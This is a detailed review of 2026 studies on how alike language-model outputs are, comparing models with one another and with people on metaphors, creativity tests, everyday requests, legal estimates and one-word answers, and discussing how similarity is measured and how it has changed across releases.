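Averaged over the twelve topics, the within-model spread was 0.191 and the pooled spread was 0.341. The gap of 0.150, or 44% of the pooled spread, comes from differences between models. Pooling 15 models gave nearly 80% more spread than a typical single model, even though they came from only three developers.

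These figures also imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between replies from different models, below the range of 0.71 to 0.82 in the original study. The original prompts included summaries and explanations as well as metaphors, so the lower figure isn't evidence that newer models have become less similar. The gap shows how much measured similarity between models can depend on the choice of prompts.

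### Five ways to ask for a less obvious metaphor

Jiang and colleagues had tried a different sampling method and paraphrases of the prompt, but not prompts that ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the plain request, "Write a metaphor about {topic}", with five versions that they fixed in advance:

- The first asked for a creative metaphor.
- Another asked for an original and memorable one without clichés.
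- A third asked the model to draw on an unexpected domain and promised bonus points for creativity.
- The poet version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- The last asked the model to think of the metaphor most language models would write, and then to choose a different approach.

Each of the 15 models answered each version 50 times for each of the twelve topics. On average, every version increased the spread within models and in the pool. Of the five versions, the poet prompt raised the pooled spread the most, from 0.341 to 0.443, so the average similarity fell from about 0.66 to 0.56. The instruction to avoid what other models would write raised the pooled spread the least, by about 10%.

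The critics also used effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions in the embedding space a set of replies uses. Like the effective number of answers, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it is calculated from each direction's share of the variation. Under the poet prompt, effective rank rose from 17 to 29 within a model and from 44 to 120 in the pool.

Most of the gain came from each model varying its own replies, while differences between the models changed much less. By Rao's measure, four of the five prompts slightly reduced the spread of the models' average replies, and the prompt about an unexpected domain raised it by 4%. Effective rank between models rose by 7% to 26%. The models' average replies therefore stayed about as close to one another as before but varied in a few more directions.

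Longer replies don't explain the gain. The poet prompt produced the largest gain but the shortest replies. Across the prompts, typical reply length ranged from about three-quarters to three times the original.

It is less clear whether the prompts led to new ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted replies to the plain request, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid what other models would write by idea. Among the replies it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% with the plain request to 34% with the poet prompt and 35% with the avoidance prompt. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 and 3.97, respectively, but chance could easily produce these changes.

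However, this test was poorly suited to finding rare ideas. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 replies shared it, so no topic could have more than ten counted ideas. Under the two prompts, the share of replies that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of these replies may be original metaphors that no other reply used, which is what the prompts asked for, and others may just be hard to classify. The data can't show how many are of each kind. The critics therefore claim only that the measured spread increased and that the most common idea became less dominant.

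They also did not test the quality of the answers. A model can easily avoid the cliché that time is a river by using a confusing metaphor instead, and a reader might well prefer the cliché.

### Whether the remedy has to come from training

The Infinity-Chat study concluded that developers need to preserve diversity during training, partly because min-p sampling had left most replies similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence that other methods applied after training would fail too. They also doubt that min-p was a fair test. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer and two co-authors had re-analysed the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in either quality or diversity. The Infinity-Chat study also didn't test any change to training, so it has no direct evidence that one would help.

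The objection to the inference is sound. The argument about min-p is a little harder to support, because very high similarity scores became rarer when the original researchers used min-p, though they also raised the temperature to 2.0.

The prompting results show that a model that defaults to the river metaphor can produce others, which rules out the strong claim that only new training can make replies more varied. Jiang and colleagues also had a more modest concern, that users shouldn't have to select special settings for each kind of request. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that companies could add instructions for variety automatically. The software would still have to recognize when a user wants variety, because an instruction to be startling would do harm in a reply about drug doses. Until companies do this, most people will get whatever a plain request produces.

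### What the critics reproduced and what the original researchers had conceded

The re-evaluation broadly confirmed the original finding that within-model similarity typically exceeds 0.8. Similarity averaged 0.805 across the twelve topics and 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the newer generation had solved the problem, the average should have been lower. The agreement is only approximate, since the prompts and models differ and the average exceeded 0.8 on only six of the twelve topics.

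Jiang and colleagues anticipated some of the criticism in an appendix, where they write that their analysis, including the contrast between the river and the weaver, may oversimplify creative expression, and that some convergence among models is statistically expected. The main text is less cautious. It describes two clusters, uses randomly paired replies as the baseline and calls for training-level solutions.

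### A validated measure and a human baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues used cosine similarity to make their results comparable with the original results, but they don't trust it. They argue that no measure of similarity in meaning has been properly validated on the kind and quantity of text that researchers now study. They say that using a language model to rate similarity would be circular, because such models favour text that resembles their own. They regard their own labels as safer, since the labeller only had to name an idea and a reader can check the answer.

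They propose collecting human judgments of how similar replies are, then checking which automatic measure best matches those judgments and at what threshold. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) does part of this, using human similarity ratings for replies from the Infinity-Chat data.

A better measure would still need human answers for comparison. The river has been a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, so a pool of models that often produces it could have lost variety or could be reproducing what people write. Many people asked to complete "as busy as a" would give the same word, so even the identical mottos from two Qwen models are hard to interpret without knowing how often people would write the same motto.

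Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on standardized creativity tasks and found that models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, according to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three Infinity-Chat prompts in a small pilot, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

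## Comparisons with human answers

Three studies gave people and models the same questions and compared how similar the answers were within each group. One used creativity tests, another used everyday requests to a chatbot, and the third used legal questions with numerical answers. In all three, the models' answers were mostly more alike than the people's, though the size of the difference is harder to establish. None of the studies used the Infinity-Chat prompts.

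### Creativity tests for people and models

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, used three standard tests from psychology:

- In the Alternate Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants.
- In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "snow" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each one following naturally from what came before.
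- In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

According to *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers recruited 102 people through Prolific, removed bots and checked that participants paid attention. They gave the same tests to 22 models but used only seven in the main comparison, each from a different developer, so that models from the same family couldn't inflate the similarity. The seven included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

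Creativity tests usually score each participant separately. For example, a list of ten nouns scores well if their meanings are far apart. On these scores, the models did slightly better than people on two of the tests and slightly worse on Forward Flow. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed such comparisons and found that in most of them, models scored above the average person but below the best human performers.

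The Divergent Association Task scores each list of nouns separately, so a hundred people could hand in the same excellent list and all score well. GPT-4 Turbo's lists show some of this repetition. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) report in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that over 90% of them included the word "ocean".

### Population-level variability

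Wenger and Kenett therefore also measured how much answers differ across a whole group, which they call population-level variability. They embedded each answer and calculated the distance between every two participants' answers to the same prompt as 1 minus their cosine similarity. A higher average distance means a more varied group. Each pair compares two different people or two different models, so a model's repetition of its own answers doesn't count. They used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so their values aren't comparable with those from the Infinity-Chat study.

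| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variability: models | Variability: people | Effect size for variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

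$$\text{effect size}=\frac{\mu_{\text{people}}-\mu_{\text{models}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 counts as large. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 2.2 means that two randomly chosen models give more similar answers than two randomly chosen people about 94% of the time. For the Divergent Association Task, the figure is about 84%.

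The paper's p-values, some below $10^{-70}$, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test for the Alternate Uses Task treats more than 10,000 pairs as independent observations, although the pairs come from only 109 people and models, each of which appears in many pairs. Seven models are also a small sample for estimating how alike models are in general. Still, the differences are large enough that more careful statistics would probably not reverse them.

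### Controlling for the form of the answers

Part of the similarity comes from vocabulary. Models' answers shared far more words than people's did, and texts with the same words have similar embeddings. Some of that overlap could come from how models phrase uses rather than which uses they propose. For example, if every model wrote four-word phrases that began with "making" or "writing", their lists would look alike even if the uses differed.

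The researchers' first prompt made this more likely. It gave "write a poem; fly a kite; walk a dog" as an example of the format, and the models wrote longer phrases than people did. The final prompt dropped the example and allowed single words, which brought the models' answers much closer to people's in length. The models' variability rose only from 0.427 to 0.459, still far below people's 0.738.

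As a stricter control, Wenger and Kenett compared only the one-word uses. Variability was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original, and the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1. They conclude that models' answers are alike in substance and not just in structure. The remaining gap supports this conclusion, but its smaller size suggests that phrasing contributed a good deal to the original gap. However, one-word answers exclude the more elaborate uses, where people may differ most, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

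The other two tests need no such control, since everyone who takes them writes a list of words.

### Llama models compared with unrelated models

The researchers also gave five Llama models the Alternate Uses Task, with ten objects including a brick and a tire, to test whether models from one family are more alike than unrelated ones. Average variability was 0.441 among the Llama models and 0.445 among the unrelated ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). In the researchers' plot, most of the distances between Llama models look slightly smaller, but a few large ones pull the average up. Dolan writes that the similarity was more pronounced among models from the same company, a stronger claim than these averages support.

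The test also can't rule out an effect of model family, because the researchers estimated its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference, at 0.01. The much larger Infinity-Chat dataset did show a small family effect.

### Asking the models to be more creative

Instructions had a clearer effect on variability than model family did. With a baseline instruction that they were helpful assistants, the models scored 0.459 for variability on the Alternate Uses Task. This rose to 0.503 when they were instead told to give imaginative, outside-the-box answers, and to 0.576 when they were also told that they were about to take a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score. People scored 0.738, so the strongest instruction closed about 42% of the gap between the baseline and people.

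An instruction to be as bland and unoriginal as possible also increased variability, to 0.492. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving the models away from their default answers, whether or not the instruction asks for creativity.

Dolan says these instructions completely failed to reduce uniformity, which is too harsh given the 42%. He also reports that when Wenger and Kenett tried higher temperatures, the answers became more varied but quickly turned into gibberish that no longer met the tests' requirements.

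It isn't clear how far these findings extend beyond the tests. Dolan notes that the study covered only verbal tasks and only commercial models with safety training. Models may also have learned from published answers to well-known tests. If several models learned the same list of uses for a brick, they would look alike on the Alternate Uses Task and perhaps less alike on an unpublished request.

### Everyday requests in 13 languages

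Davey and colleagues took prompts that resemble ordinary chatbot use from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that about 13,500 volunteers wrote to help train assistants. They chose 390 open-ended prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human replies. They then compared about three human replies per prompt with the replies of 23 open-weight models from five families.

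| Replies compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two replies from the same model | 0.857 |
| Replies from two different models | 0.750 |
| Replies from two different people | 0.657 |

The gap of 0.200 between the top and bottom rows is the largest, but it compares a single model with several people. One person answering the same prompt 50 times would presumably repeat themselves too, and the study has no data on how much. Davey and colleagues make the comparison deliberately because, they argue, most people hear from many other people but consult the same model, so a model less varied than a group of people could narrow the thinking of everyone who relies on it.

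A fairer test of whether models resemble one another more than people do is to compare the similarity between different models with the similarity between different people. The gap is 0.093, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.078 to 0.108. The interval widens to 0.055 to 0.126 when it also accounts for the choice of languages.

Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did on average, so the gap doesn't depend on a few unusual models. The other eight pairs all include Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, the two smallest models in the study, which often write incoherently in languages other than English. Same-family pairs don't explain the gap either, since even the two least similar families had a similarity of 0.717, above the figure for people.

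### The reversal in Basque

Different models' answers were more alike than people's answers in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike, and the difference was statistically significant.

This probably doesn't mean that models have more ideas in Basque. Basque is among the three study languages that the models translate into worst, and the smaller models sometimes produced incoherent strings of characters in it, which lower the similarity score without adding ideas. The Basque prompts might also have invited more similar human answers. Volunteers wrote separate prompts for each language instead of translating one set, so differences between languages partly reflect differences in topic.

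More generally, models that translated better into a language also repeated themselves more in it, relative to people. The pattern remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases where a model often failed to reply in the right language, so those failures don't fully explain it. They don't claim that better language skills cause the repetition, but an average that includes weak models may well understate how similar the more capable ones are.

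### Long replies and short replies

The most serious problem with this comparison is that models' replies averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Two long answers to a question about insomnia might both cover caffeine, screens and regular bedtimes, while two short ones might each mention a different one of these. The long answers would then look more alike even if the people who wrote the short ones had thought of all three.

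Davey and colleagues tested this by cutting every text to 500 characters. The gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people barely changed. It fell from 0.143 to 0.134 with the BGE-M3 embedding model (using 10 of the 50 replies per prompt), and from 0.141 to 0.138 when they measured shared four-character strings.

The researchers acknowledge that cutting texts is a crude way to equalize length. It shortened 80% of the models' replies but only 38% of people's, so the comparison was often between the opening of a long reply and a complete short one. If models open their replies in similar ways, the cut texts could be especially alike. Asking the models for short replies would be a better test. In 63% of model-prompt combinations, none of the 50 replies was as short as a human one.

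These checks also covered only repeated answers from a single model. The gap of 0.093 between different models and different people comes from full-length replies and a single embedding model. Switching to BGE-M3 reduced the gap for repeated answers from 0.200 to 0.143. If the 0.093 gap shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.07. It would probably remain positive, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

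Five of the eight Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers embedded this reasoning together with the reply, which makes the similarity scores for Qwen3 models hard to interpret. This can't explain the overall result, because in the six family pairings without Qwen3, the models' answers were also more alike than people's answers.

The human data also has weaknesses. Three answers give only three pairs per prompt, which is too few to judge any single prompt, though random errors should largely cancel out over 390 prompts. It is less clear whether volunteers on one crowdsourcing project represent people in general. Because they were writing to train an assistant, they may have shared an idea of what a good reply looks like. That would make their answers more alike than other people's, and the measured gap would be too small. They may also have put in different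 amounts of effort. If one volunteer wrote a sentence and another wrote a page with the same advice, the embeddings of their answers would differ, and the gap would overstate how much people's ideas vary.

### Numerical judgments about what is reasonable

Numerical answers can be compared without the problems of length and embeddings. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Wenger and two co-authors collected answers from people and 26 models to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. Laws often use the word "reasonable" to avoid setting a number, so sensible people can give different answers.

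The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific. About half were asked for reasonable quantities and the rest for ideal quantities. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 1 and was instructed to give only the number, with no reasoning.

The researchers compared the spread of the answers using the Brown–Forsythe test, which measures how far each answer is from its group's median and tests whether the average distance differs between groups. The difference in spread was significant for 20 of the 25 questions after correction for multiple tests.

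This test alone doesn't show which group varies more. For that, the researchers report the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the group's median:

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,\lvert y_i-\operatorname{median}(y)\rvert$$

They list it for 22 questions. Models varied less than people on 13 of these, equally on four and more on five. Some examples:

| Question | MAD for models | MAD for people |
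|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 0 | 3 |
| Share of a car manufacturer's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 2 | 5 |
| Price of a permit for a demonstration ($) | 0 | 75 |
| Monthly balance on a credit card with a $30,000 limit ($) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 60 | 8 |
| Difference between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage (miles) | 2,000 | 100 |

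Models' answers are therefore not always more uniform than people's. Some of the exceptions may arise because the models gave larger estimates, which tend to vary more. For immigrant detention, the models' median was 90 days and people's was 10. Divided by the median, the deviation was slightly smaller for models (0.67) than for people (0.8).

The study pools all answers from all models, which mixes repetition by one model with agreement between models. But for some questions, models from different developers must agree. A MAD of zero means that at least half the answers are identical. The researchers kept 509 model answers about traffic stops, with no more than 20 from any one model, so at least 13 models must have answered 15 minutes at least once. No two developers in the study have 13 models between them, so these models must come from at least three developers.

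Whether such agreement is a fault depends on the question. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. This is a common legal notice period, and a group of well-informed people might give the same answer. The researchers object that the models treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and so leave out the disagreement it allows.

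### Chatbot use and the choice of participants

Researchers who collect human answers online now have to consider whether participants used a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned their pilot for this reason. Wenger and Kenett compared their data with earlier surveys of 92 to 146 participants, depending on the test. Widespread copying from chatbots should have made the new answers more alike than the earlier ones. They were slightly more alike on the Alternate Uses Task but more varied on the other two tests. Widespread copying is therefore unlikely, although the comparison can't rule out a few cases.

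In the legal study, people took under seven minutes on average to answer all 25 questions and a short questionnaire about themselves. That left little time to consult a chatbot or to think, so some of the variety in their answers may come from hurried guesses rather than considered disagreement. Longer tasks allow more thought but make it more tempting to paste in a model's answer, so a human baseline would be harder to collect for stories or essays than for single numbers.

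The result can also depend on whom the researchers recruit. Across the 25 legal questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of people outside each group. The differences were small (effect sizes of 0.10 to 0.25). Nearly three-quarters of the participants who gave reasonable quantities were white, so a more varied group might have produced a wider range of answers.

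### How much of the human baseline these studies provide

For these tasks, there is fairly strong evidence that models' answers resemble one another more than people's do. Long replies may account for some of the gap in the chatbot study, but they can't explain the results for word lists or numbers. Wenger and Kenett found large gaps between models and people using seven models from different developers, so a shared model family can't explain the similarity.

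Davey and colleagues' average of 0.657 for people cannot serve as a baseline for the Infinity-Chat results because it comes from different prompts. Similarity depends so heavily on the prompt that subtracting this average from the figures Jiang and colleagues reported would give a meaningless number.

None of the three studies counted the distinct ideas in longer texts by people, either. Nobody knows, for instance, how often people would compare time to a river. To find out, researchers would need to have a few hundred people write a metaphor about time without a chatbot, then label their answers the same way as the models'.

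## Content, form and change over time

Two studies from 2026 examined whether models are growing more alike across releases. They agree on embedding distance, the one measure they share, but their broader findings appear to conflict. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that answers from different providers have become more similar since 2023. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Ziliang Qiu and three co-authors, 2026) measured 25 properties of models' replies and found that models had become less alike on most of the properties that changed between 2024 and 2026.

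### Embedding distances since 2023

Patel and colleagues collected answers from 68 models (the paper's counts vary between 67 and 69) by 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat test prompts and to each of ten prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test about everyday objects. They set temperature and top-p to 1.0, so sampling excluded no tokens.

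The researchers used the same embedding model and distance measure as Wenger and Kenett. For the Alternate Uses Task, they embedded each model's whole list of uses for an object as a single text.

The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine successive bins of three. They compared only models from different providers in the same bin, so each model's answers were set against those of its contemporaries. They then fitted a straight line:

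$$\bar d_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,b_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\bar d_{ij}$ is the average distance between models $i$ and $j$ across the prompts, $b_{ij}$ is the number of their bin, from 1 to 9, and $\beta$ is the average change from one bin to the next.

| Prompts | Pairs of models | Change per bin | Average distance, first bin | Average distance, last bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 273 | −0.01385 | about 0.50 | below 0.40 |
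| Infinity-Chat | 268 | −0.00167 | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

Over the eight steps from the first bin to the last, these slopes add up to a fall in distance of 0.111 on the Alternate Uses Task, more than a fifth of the starting value, and 0.013 on Infinity-Chat, about 4%. So the convergence on ordinary requests is slight, and most of it is in releases from 2025 onward.

Some providers released many more models than others. To keep those providers from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider in each bin. All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a provider.

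The decline could still depend on the choice of prompts, which the resampling didn't vary, or on the particular answers, which it couldn't vary because there was only one per model and prompt. The resampling also can't correct for changes in which providers were releasing models. The earliest bins contain few models, and the researchers report that the most influential data points are concentrated there, so a handful of models from 2023 could account for a good part of the decline.

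The larger result, on the Alternate Uses Task, could also arise because newer models write lists with more similar lengths or phrasing, which would reduce the distance between the lists even if the uses were as different as before. Wenger and Kenett found that phrasing mattered a good deal on this test, and Patel and colleagues leave checks on length and wording to future work.

### What readers count as similar

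Qiu and colleagues doubted that one embedding score could measure how similar replies are, so they first asked people. They took 90 pairs of replies with a wide range of embedding similarity from the Infinity-Chat data. They also edited some replies to add or remove headings, bullet points and stock openings or closings without changing the content.

Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the pairs from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). On the first day they rated overall similarity. On the second day they rated meaning (what the replies say) and form (how they are written) separately. Three of them rated each pair.

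Overall similarity ratings depended mostly on meaning, but also on form. The Spearman correlation with overall similarity was 0.714 for meaning, with form held constant, and 0.326 for form, with meaning held constant. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

They then compared the ratings with their 25 automatic measures. Some, including the usual embedding of the whole reply, cover content. Others cover vocabulary, grammar, layout and style, such as how common the words are, how often a reply uses lists and whether it opens with a phrase like "Great question".

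One of the content measures, InfoMatch, works sentence by sentence. It embeds every sentence of both replies and finds each sentence's closest match in the other reply. For sentences $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ it calculates

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j\cos(a_i,b_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i\cos(a_i,b_j),\qquad \text{InfoMatch}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Two replies score high only if most of what each says has a counterpart in the other. BLEU, an older measure from machine translation, instead counts the sequences of up to four words that two texts share.

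| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning (95% interval) | Correlation with judged form (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole reply | 0.417 (0.220 to 0.586) | 0.140 (−0.073 to 0.340) |
| InfoMatch | 0.606 (0.462 to 0.722) | 0.263 (0.059 to 0.448) |
| BLEU | 0.538 (0.358 to 0.688) | 0.325 (0.104 to 0.514) |
| Whether the replies match in using lists | 0.161 (−0.053 to 0.365) | 0.590 (0.458 to 0.708) |

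The correlation between embedding similarity and judged form is not statistically significant. Embedding similarity does follow judged meaning, but only moderately.

Embedding similarity can be high even when two replies differ in content and form. In one pair, both replies explain what a linear graph is, and their embedding similarity is 0.852. The first correctly says that the two end points each have one connection, while the second says that every point has two, which would make the graph a loop. The first reply is also far longer, with headings and sections on applications. The raters gave the pair 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

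The advantage of sentence-level matching is less certain than the gap between 0.606 and 0.417 suggests, because the two intervals overlap and the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference. The selection of pairs may also have lowered the correlation for embeddings. The researchers left out the 5% of pairs with the highest embedding similarity and the 5% with the lowest, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

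The raters also disagreed about meaning. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning. Most disagreements were small, with 81.5% of the meaning ratings for the same pair within a point of each other, but no automatic measure can closely match human judgments that vary this much.

Embedding models can capture form if developers train them to. StyleDistance, which was built to capture writing style, had a correlation of 0.509 with judged form. The general-purpose embedding models that most of this research uses miss form.

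### Eighteen models on 25 measures

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues drew 300 prompts from the full Infinity-Chat dataset, 50 from each of its six categories. They removed instructions about style and format because a request for bullet points would make any two replies look alike. Of the 18 models, 15 were open-weight models from five families, and the other three were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. A judge model discarded replies that were off topic, unfinished or mixed with leaked reasoning, which left 279 prompts with at least 30 usable replies from every model.

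The 25 measures have different units, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ and $D_{\text{inter}}$ are the average within-model and cross-model distances between replies, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between replies drawn at random from all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 if replies from two models differ no more than replies from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

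| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| InfoMatch | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

For embeddings and BLEU the calculation is

$$N_{\text{embedding}}=\frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101}=\frac{0.719}{0.794}\approx 0.905,\qquad N_{\text{BLEU}}=\frac{0.992-0.939}{0.992-0.837}=\frac{0.053}{0.155}\approx 0.34$$

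Embeddings have the highest $N$ of all 25 measures, and the researchers conclude that models say similar things in different words.

This conclusion depends on using random pairs as the baseline, and those pairs mostly answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues had criticized that kind of baseline because any two replies to the same prompt will be more similar than the random pairs. The choice of baseline has a large effect here. If the baseline were instead pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, and their average embedding distance were 0.30, $N$ for embeddings would be 0.124 divided by 0.199, or 0.62.

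Without any reference, the order of the two measures reverses. The distance between models is 74% larger than the distance within a model when measured with embeddings, but only 12% larger with BLEU. One model's replies to the same prompt already share few word sequences, so replies from different models can't share many fewer.

The score can also miss similarity in habits that don't depend on the prompt. If every model either always or never began with "Sure!", random pairs of replies would differ about as often as pairs that answer the same prompt, so $N$ would be close to 0 even if 17 of the 18 models had the same habit. This partly explains the low score for stock openings, although the raw distances clearly show that models differ. Two replies from the same model differ in whether they use such an opening 7% of the time, compared with 32% for two replies from different models.

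Qiu and colleagues concede part of this. They cite the objection to random pairs, acknowledge that the reference isn't a strict upper bound for measures that the prompt hardly affects, and ask readers to treat $N$ as a relative ranking. They also don't use $N$ to study change over time.

### From 2024 to 2026

The trend analysis covers the 15 open-weight models, one release per year from each of five families: Gemma, Qwen, GLM, OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) and Granite (IBM). Qiu and colleagues counted a change as significant if the 95% interval from resampling the prompts excluded zero.

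The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so models have become more repetitive in many respects, including form. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those.

| Property of the replies | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole reply | −10.0% |
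| InfoMatch (sentence by sentence) | +9.6% |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrase | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrase | +169.0% |

Models became more alike in whether they use lists and how they divide a reply into paragraphs, both of which readers notice when they judge form. Differences between models grew most in vocabulary and in stock phrases such as "Let me know if you have any questions". Variation in whether models end with an offer of help doesn't give users a wider choice of ideas.

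The count of 14 out of 21 is a poor summary of how much useful variety users gained. It gives a stock closing phrase the same weight as the content of the reply, and some of the measures overlap, such as whether a reply contains a list and how many items are in it.

InfoMatch is the most important exception, because it measures content and matched readers' judgments best. Its 9.6% increase in distance may partly reflect differences in reply length. If one reply makes five points and another makes the same five plus fifteen more, most sentences in the longer reply have no close match, so measured similarity falls. Models' replies differed more in length in 2026 than in 2024, so sentence-level distance could have risen even if the models' main points were no more different. Comparing replies of similar length would test this.

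The sample has only five models per year, which make ten pairs. Each developer is in four of those pairs, so the average could change considerably if one developer dropped closing phrases. Resampling the prompts doesn't account for this, because every resample contains the same 15 models.

The releases differ in other ways besides date. The Gemma model grew from 9 to 12 billion parameters, the Qwen model shrank from 14 to 9 billion, and the latest OLMo model has a different architecture and is an intermediate training checkpoint, the only one its developers released. The researchers present the trends as descriptive and don't attribute them to any one cause.

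### How both results can be right

The two studies agree on embedding distance. Patel and colleagues found that it fell by about 4% on Infinity-Chat prompts, and Qiu and colleagues found that it fell by 10%. The studies used different embedding models, covered different periods and tested mostly different systems. The apparent contradiction comes from the measures that only Qiu and colleagues used.

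The cross-model distance is the within-model distance plus the gap between the models. In the 18-model comparison, the embedding distance of 0.176 is 0.101 within models plus a gap of 0.075. These two parts can move in opposite directions, so even the shared result doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming less distinct from one another.

Suppose two models start with a within-model distance of 0.15 and a gap of 0.05, which makes the distance between them 0.20. Later, each model's answers become more alike, so the within-model distance falls to 0.10, while the gap grows to 0.08. The distance between the models has then fallen by 10%, to 0.18, even though they have become easier to tell apart.

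Patel and colleagues can't distinguish this from real convergence between models, because they have only one answer from each model per prompt. They acknowledge that repeated answers would give a fuller picture. Their result still matters to someone who asks several models the same question once, who gets less varied answers whichever explanation is correct.

Qiu and colleagues measured both within-model and cross-model distances, and on some properties the models clearly became less alike. For word frequency, which reflects how common a reply's words are, the within-model distance fell from 0.097 to 0.080 while the cross-model distance rose from 0.138 to 0.183, so the gap between them more than doubled, from 0.041 to 0.103.

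The two studies also cover different kinds of models. Patel and colleagues included about as many closed models as open-weight ones. The trend in Qiu and colleagues' study comes entirely from small open-weight models. The three models they accessed through an API are lightweight versions, because collecting at least 30 replies per prompt from larger systems would have been expensive. Larger proprietary systems, which most chatbot users use, may behave differently, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

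### One-word answers across releases

A third study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), compares answers without embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and ran each prompt eight times per model. Because every answer is a single word, two answers either match or don't, and neither length nor style can affect the comparison. For the tree prompt, 95% of all answers were "oak".

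Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up a share $p$ of those answers scores about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. A low average means a model mostly gives the common answer.

Across 58 models from six major providers, later releases tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score (p = 0.042). But some providers' recent releases in the sample are mostly small, fast models, which alone could create a trend. When Parikh compared small models with small ones and flagships with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.42).

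The trend differed by provider. GPT models became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, as did Gemini, Grok and Qwen models. Claude models did too until Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all 105 models at 1.00. Several later Claude models gave less common answers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, though others stayed close to the common ones. DeepSeek's models showed no consistent trend. Without Claude, the decline is significant even after the correction for size, but Parikh notes that he chose to exclude Claude after seeing the data.

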